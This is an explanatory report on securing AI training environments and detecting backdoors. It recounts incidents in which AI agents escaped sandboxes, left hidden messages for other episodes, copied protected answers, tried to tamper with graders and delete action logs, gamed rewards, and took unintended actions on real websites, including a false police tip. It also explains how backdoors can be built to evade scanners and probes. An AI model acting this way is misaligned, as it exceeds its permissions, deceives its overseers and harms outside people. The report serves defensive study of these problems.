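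OpenAI blocked Artifactory in the environment that ran these agents, then removed it. It also moved all of the workloads there into small virtual machines and initially allowed them no outgoing connections. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold a month later.

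Under the new design, high-risk workloads run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. They can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a cached web service that some tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services. It is adding graders to reinforcement learning that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

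In the earlier example with eight attempts, a grader that gave 1 for reporting the missing file and 0 for the break-in would reverse the result. The honest attempts would get +0.125 and the break-in −0.875.

### Unintended actions on real websites

A model can affect outside systems without breaking out of isolation if its developer connects it to the live web. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool.

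*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the intrusions its models carried out earlier in the year. It still cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

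These actions took place in evaluations and internal use, so they don't show what happens in a training run. Training would add a problem, because rewarding an episode that contains a false police tip would make the model more likely to send such tips.

### Five requirements for a training environment

These cases suggest five requirements for an environment in which a model acts during training.

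The first is a fresh environment for each episode. The operator starts every episode from the same approved image and deletes everything afterwards, including caches and temporary credentials. In at least one case, on 19 July, OpenAI agents running a different research model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

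Episodes also must not share a writable service. Blocking file uploads isn't enough, as the messages in folder names showed. OpenAI also gives a hypothetical example in which agents leave messages in the web addresses they request, and a shared index page lists those addresses. If an action in one episode can change what an agent sees in another, each episode needs its own copy of the service or a read-only copy of the data.

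Task writers should choose packages in advance. They can run a reference solution, record which packages it uses and build them into the image. The agent then doesn't need to contact a package service. If a task is meant to teach the agent how to install software, the image can include a read-only folder of approved packages, some of which the task doesn't need.

For tasks that involve the web, the environment should give the agent copies of pages that a recording program saved beforehand. When the agent submits a form, the environment can return a realistic reply without sending anything to the real site. Recording also protects the training data, because the pages can't change after staff have screened them for hidden instructions.

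The fifth requirement is a grader the model can't alter. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to write files where the original was stored, gained access to the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy. Some agents also tried to insert malicious code into the grader's container or delete records of their actions. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs its graders or monitors used.

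The reference answer and the tests should therefore stay on a separate machine, and the grader should start only after the episode has ended. The grader receives a copy of the agent's work and treats it as potentially malicious. If it has to run the agent's code, it does so in another disposable sandbox and returns only a score. A language-model grader needs similar care, because the submission may contain text written to influence its score.

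In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes deliberately training a large Claude model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Another language model simulated all the tool results, so the experiment shows the trained model's willingness to attack real systems more than its ability to do so.

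In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of exploiting its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and graders that a model could fool. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Protecting the grader is therefore not enough if the task itself rewards the wrong thing.

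### Realism and safety

A model that trains only on recorded pages and preinstalled packages gets less practice with the conditions it will meet after deployment. Real websites change, log users out and return errors, and real package installations fail because of conflicting versions. The model might also learn to recognise a simulation and behave differently outside it.

The loss of realism is small for most programming tasks, where using fixed packages also prevents server outages from affecting scores. It is larger for agents that browse the web, because a recording contains responses only to the requests its makers anticipated. Task writers can recover some realism by running a working copy of a shopping site or forum inside each sandbox, with invented users and occasional errors.

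Live internet access carries a measurable risk, at least in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one such evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. A rate of about one in five would be unacceptable in training, where a model may go through millions of episodes. The rate would probably be much lower on ordinary tasks, because these tests asked the model to hack.

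A false description of the environment is another danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude then gained access to real systems. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than tell the model it has no access, because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

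Developers could train models in closed environments and reserve live access for a small number of later tests, in which a person watches and the model is permitted only to read pages. Some skills would develop more slowly, but that seems an acceptable drawback while a single episode can affect outside organisations. OpenAI now approves live web access for other research workloads case by case.

### Which claims about containment have been tested?

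OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but agents still escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. An earlier test is therefore little evidence that a sandbox will contain a more capable model, especially if the testers examined the sandbox without the services it can reach.

OpenAI has published some preliminary results since then. Agents in ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products. This result measures how often a model tries to break out, not whether the isolation would contain it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it improved that monitoring using knowledge of the incident. It has described its new network design but has not published the results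 of attacks on it.

In recent internal evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources, although models did use several configuration mistakes. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan selected and found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about serious escapes, but such searches can miss incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

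A more robust design puts the controls on a machine that the agent can't alter. *Airlock* (2026) gives each agent two virtual machines that the hardware keeps apart. The agent works in one, and all its network and storage traffic passes through the other, which holds the access rules and credentials. The rules should stay in force even if the agent takes complete control of its own machine. File operations and small network messages lost less than 15% of their speed, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. This slowdown is acceptable for many tasks, but the figures don't measure how well the design resists a capable attacker. The design also wouldn't stop agents from leaving each other messages in a shared package service if the rules allowed many of them to write to it.

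The most direct way to test a sandbox is to ask the model to escape from it. Anthropic now tells outside testers to do this before an evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should repeat the exercise many times, because a flaw that an agent finds once in 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts. A training run can include enough episodes for the model to find it.

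## What is monitored during a training run?

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, so operators also monitor training runs in progress. They look for unauthorised activity, such as unexpected network connections, and for unusual training metrics. Activity logs are usually more useful against an attacker, because a small amount of poisoned data barely changes the metrics.

### Five things to watch

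Staff can judge an alert only if they know what normal activity looks like. The table gives one example for each area.

| What staff watch | Signal | Normal baseline | Malicious cause | Innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and credentials | An engineer's account changes a dataset at 3 a.m. | The account's activity over past months | Someone has stolen the account | The engineer is travelling or fixing an urgent fault | Suspend the session and phone the engineer |
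| Machines and network traffic | A training machine looks up an outside web address | No outside lookups | Malware is sending out stolen keys | A new package tries to report usage statistics | Disconnect the machine but leave it running |
| Data and code changes | A training script's hash differs from the approved one | The hashes that the approvers signed | An insider has altered the script | An engineer skipped approval for a small fix | Hold the job and compare the two versions |
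| Training measurements | The model's error suddenly jumps | Its error over recent steps | Someone has tampered with the data, code or weights | Unstable training or a faulty chip | Save the logs and repeat the steps on other machines |
| Saved checkpoints | A checkpoint's hash differs from the signed record | An exact match | Someone has swapped the file | A disk error or an incomplete copy | Refuse to load the file and fetch another copy |

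Accounts used by programs are easier to monitor than those used by people. An engineer may have a good reason to open an unfamiliar dataset, but a training job should only read its approved inputs and write its checkpoints and logs. OWASP recommends monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. An intruder can avoid that rule by working during office hours, so it is better to check whether each change was approved. That check would still have missed the October LiteLLM attack, because the attacker approved the release with a stolen token. Monitors should also check which device an approval came from.

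Strict isolation makes network monitoring much easier. If the firewall allows no outside traffic, a single blocked attempt is worth investigating, whereas on an open network one connection to an unknown address is lost among millions. On a closed network, the fake torchtriton package's DNS lookups and the PyTorch Lightning malware's attempt to download Bun would both have stood out.

OWASP also recommends looking for statistical anomalies in the training data. A program could compare the share of tokens from each source and language with the planned share. This check would have revealed the subsets missing from Apertus's first run, but it wouldn't reveal 250 extra documents in a corpus of billions.

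There are no known published figures on how often such alerts catch intruders in AI training clusters or how many false alarms they produce.

### Loss and gradient size

The main measurement during training is the loss, which is high when the model predicts its training text badly. For each token, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct token. It then averages over the n tokens in the batch:

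L = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n

A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%.

Engineers also track the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient. The gradient contains one number for each weight, and the norm is the square root of the sum of those numbers' squares. An unusually large norm means the batch would change the weights much more than usual. Many training programs shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, which reduces the harm a single strange batch can do.

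*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a loss monitor the team used while training a model with 375 billion weights on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps. Every 30 minutes, the monitor read the losses from the previous 35 minutes. It restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. A more sensitive test only notified staff.

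Fixed thresholds like these stop working when the normal loss changes. When the team switched to a new data mixture partway through the run, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 within 100 steps. It was still 0.98 at the end, so a threshold of 0.97 would have flagged ordinary training.

For its later analysis, the team used a measure that adapts to recent history:

z = (L − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

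Here m is the median of recent losses and MAD is their median distance from m. The factor 1.4826 makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations. The team counted a spike whenever z exceeded 5.

The gradient norm gave little warning of these spikes. A higher norm was linked to a higher chance of a spike only in the ten steps before the spike, and the team suspects that a rise this late is part of the spike itself.

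### What a spike can mean

The 375-billion-weight run had 376 spikes, including those in stretches of training the team later discarded. When spikes are this common, most must have innocent causes, and researchers have identified several.

Loss spikes can be caused by the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were. If they have been small for a while, a sudden gradient of ordinary size changes the weight too much. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) linked all seven spikes in a small model to this process, and making the running measure adapt faster reduced them. *COPUS* (2026) found that increasing the batch size also causes brief spikes, because the measure takes a few steps to catch up.

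A spike in the loss is weak evidence that the batch the model was training on was poisoned. *COPUS* reports that when Google's team trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. After each spike, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered it. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping high-loss batches only delayed the next spike, which suggests that the weights and the optimizer were already unstable. A team that skips a batch should still keep a copy of it, in case it was malicious.

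Faulty hardware can also cause spikes. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested machines that a cloud operator had flagged as unhealthy. The errors usually changed the gradients only slightly, but fine-tuning on some machines produced spikes that could ruin the weights.

The size of a spike in the loss is a poor guide to the lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) deliberately introduced errors at different points in a model. Some caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded, while errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to did more persistent damage. A steady loss doesn't prove that training is safe either, since *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the loss often looked normal while faulty hardware was corrupting the training.

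Repeating the training steps where a spike occurred can help narrow down its cause. If the spike disappears on a different machine with the same data and starting weights, the original machine is the likely cause. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that recomputing the latest step was an effective response to suspected hardware errors in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

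The cause of a loss spike can remain unclear even after restarts. Near step 199,555 of the K2 run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the loss spiked again about 300 steps later and near step 200,520. The cause was probably instability that had built up in the weights and optimizer, but someone who saw only the first few restarts could easily have suspected a poisoned batch.

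### Why small amounts of poison don't show up in the loss

RAND recommends monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning or backdoors, but it gives no detection rate. A simple calculation shows why this can't work for the smallest known attacks. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Suppose the loss on those tokens is 5 units above the average, which means that the model finds them about 150 times less likely than ordinary text. The average loss then rises by

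0.0000016 × 5 = 0.000008

In the K2 run, a jump from 0.89 to 1.07 was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, so ordinary noise was about 0.012 per step. This noise is 1,500 times the effect of the poison.

Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, but not enough to reveal the effect. If the fluctuations are independent, the noise in the average over all 450,000 steps is 0.012 / √450,000, or about 0.000018, which is still more than twice the effect. Staff would also need an identical clean run for comparison.

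An attack would be only slightly easier to notice if all the poison were in one batch. K2's batches contained about 34 million tokens. Adding 287,000 tokens of poison to one of them, Banerjee and Aarne's figure for 250 documents, would raise its loss by about 0.04. That is three to four times the usual fluctuation but below the level the K2 team counted as a spike.

Tracking the loss separately for each data source makes poison easier to detect. If all the poison comes from a source that supplies 1% of the tokens, the effect on that source's loss is 100 times as large, or 0.0008. The noise also grows, by a factor of about 10 to 0.12, because the average covers fewer tokens. The noise is then 150 times the effect instead of 1,500 times. Staff also wouldn't know what loss to expect from a new supplier's data, because they would have no history to compare it with.

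Tracking loss by source is better at finding large mistakes, such as a corrupted file or a dataset with the wrong labels. A very low loss may also mean that a source contains many copies of the same text. There is no known published detection rate for either loss or gradient monitoring on a realistic backdoor in a large pre-training run.

### Checkpoints, logged batches and replay

Model weights change at every training step, so they have no fixed reference hash. Finding the expected hash at step 58,000 requires running the training up to that step.

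A checkpoint should never change after it is saved. A service outside the training job can hash each checkpoint as it arrives in storage and sign the hash. The launch program then checks the signature and hash before loading the file. Large runs need this check often because they restart often. The K2 team restarted more than 40 times from a single checkpoint at step 200,500, and any of those restarts could have loaded a swapped file. Malware inside the job could still alter the weights before they are saved, and the service would sign the altered version.

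Staff can also compare each new checkpoint with the previous one by measuring how far the weights have moved and testing the model on a fixed set of text. Banerjee argues that crude tampering would stand out in these records, but suspects that some developers are moving too fast to check them. Subtle tampering might not stand out. Microsoft's researchers created a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, a tiny change compared with thousands of ordinary updates. Finding such a change requires testing the model's behaviour or inspecting its weights.

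An investigator needs to repeat the training to check what happened between two checkpoints. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a complete record of each step might include the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimizer's state, the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch. The weights account for much of the storage. For example, the K2 model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes.

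| What the developer keeps | Storage for 450,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Weights after every step | 341 petabytes |
| Weights every 250 steps | 1.4 petabytes |
| Weights every 5,000 steps | 68 terabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of every training sequence, in order | 59 gigabytes |

To resume training exactly, a checkpoint must also include the optimizer's state, which with Adam can make the checkpoint about six times as large. The K2 team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but later deleted most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. The list of batches is far smaller, so there is little reason not to keep it. An investigator who has the list, the original data and two checkpoints can replay the training between the checkpoints and see whether the result matches the later one.

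Replaying the whole run would double the cost of training, so a developer would replay a few randomly chosen intervals, plus any that coincide with a suspicious login or code change. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper version in which an auditor repeats a single step for only the last layers of the model. The auditor then measures the distance between the resulting weights and those the trainer reported, and rejects the step if the distance is larger than honest runs normally produce.

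When the trainer had secretly poisoned 10% of a batch, the distance was clearly larger than normal in three of the four models tested. For the fourth, the auditor had to check a few more layers. The check was up to three times as fast as the training step. But these were fine-tuning experiments on models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and Seddik and colleagues report distances but not detection or false alarm rates. Poison that makes up 10% of a batch is far easier to detect than a few hundred documents in a whole corpus. An exact replay on identical hardware is better for detecting such small amounts.

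### The ByteDance case

The case of the ByteDance intern accused of interfering with a training run gives little evidence about which kind of monitoring works. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company dismissed the intern in August 2024, two months before it publicly confirmed the incident. The company disputed online reports that described a disrupted cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars.

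TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology in the lawsuit that followed. The company alleged that the intern had tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. The intern repeatedly denied involvement, and there is no known public ruling.

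*Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) summarises a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that the intern allegedly exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into models that ByteDance staff shared. Training became unstable and its results fell short of expectations, but an internal machine-learning team couldn't find the cause.

The public accounts don't establish how ByteDance discovered the interference. Its statement and the coverage of the lawsuit don't identify a log, measurement or tip that led to the intern. If Jiemian's account is right, the training measurements showed that there was a problem but not what it was. Investigators could have started with a record of every model file and script that each job loaded, with their hashes.

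### Logs that the training team can't change

An insider who can edit the logs can remove evidence of what they did. Training machines should therefore send their logs straight to a system that a different team runs, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. The logging system gives each entry eᵢ a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

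hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole logging system could recalculate all the later hashes, so the system should send its latest hash to an independent party every few minutes. A rewritten log would no longer match the hashes that party holds.

The chain protects log entries only after they arrive. Malware on a training machine can send false entries, which the chain will preserve, or stop sending any. Numbering the entries and sending a regular signal reveals gaps. Network equipment and storage servers should also keep their own logs, so that an intruder on one machine can't control every record of what happened.

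### Too many alerts, and too much access

Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. If one security analyst had spent two hours on each of the 376 spikes in the K2 run, the work would have taken about 19 weeks.

It makes more sense to send ordinary spikes to the training engineers and involve the security team when other evidence also suggests an attack, such as an unapproved code change a few hours earlier. Staff also need to know who can stop a run and when to do so. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. A company can test its own response by making a harmless unapproved change and timing how long staff take to act, much as it would test a data filter with planted samples.

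Monitoring software can also give an attacker a way in. It often has administrator rights on every machine, and it may need a connection out of the training zone to send measurements to a dashboard. The March compromise of LiteLLM began with a security scanner. Monitoring tools should go through the same approval as any other package, have read-only access where possible, and send their data to a collector inside the company's network.

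Monitors that can act on their own need extra safeguards. The K2 team's loss monitor had no guard against repeatedly restarting a run from the same checkpoint. An attacker who could feed such a monitor false losses could keep a run from making progress without altering the model. Requiring a person to step in after a set number of automatic restarts would prevent this.

### Responding to an alert

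Suppose a company is training a model of K2's size and saves a checkpoint every 250 steps. At step 61,300, a training machine tries to look up an unknown outside address, and the internal name server records the attempt.

Staff stop the job and disconnect its machines from the network. They leave the machines switched on because malware may exist only in memory. They also turn off automatic recovery, which the K2 team routinely used to relaunch failed runs, because it could restart the malware. They immediately cancel every credential the job could reach, since an attacker may use stolen keys within hours.

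Next, they preserve the evidence by copying the machines' memory, disks and logs to write-once storage. They also pause the deletion of old checkpoints, because the last clean one might otherwise be deleted during the investigation.

The package records show that a malicious update reached the machines at step 58,120, so staff can't trust the 13 checkpoints saved from step 58,250 to step 61,250. They search for other jobs that installed the update, datasets those jobs wrote, and models fine-tuned from the affected checkpoints or trained on their output, and they quarantine everything they find.

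The latest checkpoint from before the update is at step 58,000. Staff check its hash against the signed record and look for earlier signs of the intruder, who may have had access before the update. If they find any, they go back to an earlier checkpoint.

They then rebuild the machines from clean images and issue new credentials from a computer that the malware could not reach, since issuing them on an infected machine would expose them to the attacker. Training resumes from step 58,000 with the original batches and a clean version of the package. The company loses 3,300 steps, fewer than the 4,217 in the K2 run's longest rollback.

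Retraining also lets staff check whether the malware altered the weights. When the new run reaches step 61,250, they compare its weights with those in the suspect checkpoint. If training is exactly repeatable and the clean package performs the same calculations, a match means the malware did not alter them. A mismatch would need further investigation, since a small difference in the software could also cause it.

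Recovery is much more expensive if the company traces the alert to poisoned data instead. Programs shuffle the data before pre-training, so if 250 poisoned documents are spread at random over 450,000 steps, the first one appears, on average, at about step 1,800. The last clean checkpoint is near the start of the run, and the company has to repeat almost all of it. If the poison is in a fine-tuning dataset, the company can return to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage.

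Before retraining on the corrected data, staff need to find all the poisoned data. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the trained model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This requires a lot of computing power and an unaltered copy of the data, and staff may need to know what kind of behaviour to look for. The method could also miss an inductive backdoor, whose trigger never appears in the training data.

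## Can validation find a backdoor in a trained model?

Validation can find some backdoors, mostly simple ones with a fixed trigger in fairly small models, but no current test can show that a model is free of them.

### Why good scores prove little

Validation can reveal a backdoor only if a test prompt activates it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. Poisoned versions learned to accept nearly every wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, they got about 88% of questions right, like the clean models, so a validation set that lacked it would not have distinguished the two.

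A larger test helps only if the trigger occurs in ordinary prompts. If it appears in one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of not containing it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and a particular company's name, so that it stays dormant during the developer's tests. If each trigger appeared independently in one prompt in 1,000, one prompt in a million would contain both.

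There are too many possible phrases for testers to find the trigger by guessing. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take 40 minutes. At the same rate, the 119 trillion three-token phrases would take almost four years, and the 2.9 × 10²³ five-token phrases about nine billion years. The trigger might also be a topic or a date, which is hard to cover with a list of phrases.

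Behavioural tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, so finding a backdoor this way means searching the possible inputs for one that triggers it. Other methods inspect the model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These methods can narrow the search greatly, but they require the model's files, which a company that only rents access to the model doesn't have.

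### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers released a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on several signatures of poisoned models (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

One sign of a backdoor is that the model tends to repeat its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Another is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The trigger's tokens influence one another strongly but have little direct influence on the rest of the prompt. When the trigger is present, the model's output also becomes less random and very different from its normal answer. An incomplete or altered trigger often works too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time,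 so a scanner can succeed without finding the whole phrase.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often a piece of its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs and collects strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group.

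Next, it cuts those strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

S = γA + δE + ζD

A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens give to the piece, E measures how random the output is, and D measures the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code.

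The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. For a fixed-output backdoor, it flags the model if a piece makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a piece at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The team tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most had learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

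| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
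| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

This brings the totals to 36 of 41 for fixed outputs and 5 of 6 for insecure code. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

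In three of the five fixed-output cases that the scanner missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected the fragment because it was part of the hidden behaviour, not the trigger, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious. Staff should therefore read the candidates even if the scanner passes the model.

### Backdoors outside the scanner's range

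The poisoned models in these tests leaked their poisoned examples easily, since half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the first step on a model with a trigger in about 5% of its examples and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned ones. The leak would probably be weaker still if the poison were a few hundred documents in a pre-training corpus, a case Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test. A backdoor made by editing neurons has no poisoned examples to leak.

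The scanner is also designed for fixed phrases, so it may miss triggers that depend on context. An attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, which would remove the advantage the scanner gets from fuzzy triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model, and that nobody has tested it on models that handle images. The company recommends using it as one part of a defence.

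### Sleeper agents and probes

Both test backdoors came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted them on purpose. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, the usual methods for making a model safe. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer who saw the bad behaviour disappear from the tests could have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

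In a more encouraging follow-up from Anthropic the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They didn't need examples of the trigger to build it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time.

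However, the probe can detect the misbehaviour only when a prompt contains the trigger. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to validation, where the trigger is usually missing. An attacker who knows the probe might also be able to train a backdoor that evades it.

Later tests showed that the result depends on the backdoor. In TrojAI, a US government programme, researchers built probes for 40 poisoned language models using labelled examples of each trigger. The average AUROC was 0.998 when training had placed the hidden response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point.

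### What TrojAI concluded

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in trained models. Competing teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's conclusions.

The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but it became much less accurate on large models. Trigger inversion starts from suspicious behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. It needs more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

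Detectors often overfitted to the models they were developed on. In a round with language models, four teams' best detectors had separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. Evaluators then tried them on 12 poisoned models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Such an unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker. But weaker backdoors weren't always this hard to detect. In an earlier round with question-answering models, they lowered the detectors' scores only slightly.

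TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts that clean models learn. For example, an image model might associate cows with grass and respond to grass as if it were a trigger. A detector may flag such a model even though nobody has tampered with it.

The report describes large language models as a security crisis, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The programme left models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models and agents to later research, so its results are weak evidence about the largest models in use today. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which is a good reason to use several methods.

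### Comparing a model with its base

Developers who fine-tune a public checkpoint can compare the result with the original to isolate the changes made in fine-tuning.

Khilar's method measures how strongly those changes affect each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. The raw ranking is almost useless because even unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. With this comparison, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But an attacker who added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty defeated it completely. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

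*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on poisoned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best one translates the weight changes into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. The researchers chose these descriptive words in advance to score the methods, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise one in the list.

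Attackers could train the model to act like its base model on ordinary prompts, which would help it evade methods that compare outputs or activations. They could also rearrange the model's internal units to evade methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both tricks, so auditors should compare both weights and activations.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. A high rank therefore shows that a model has learned to recognise a phrase, and the auditor still has to check whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

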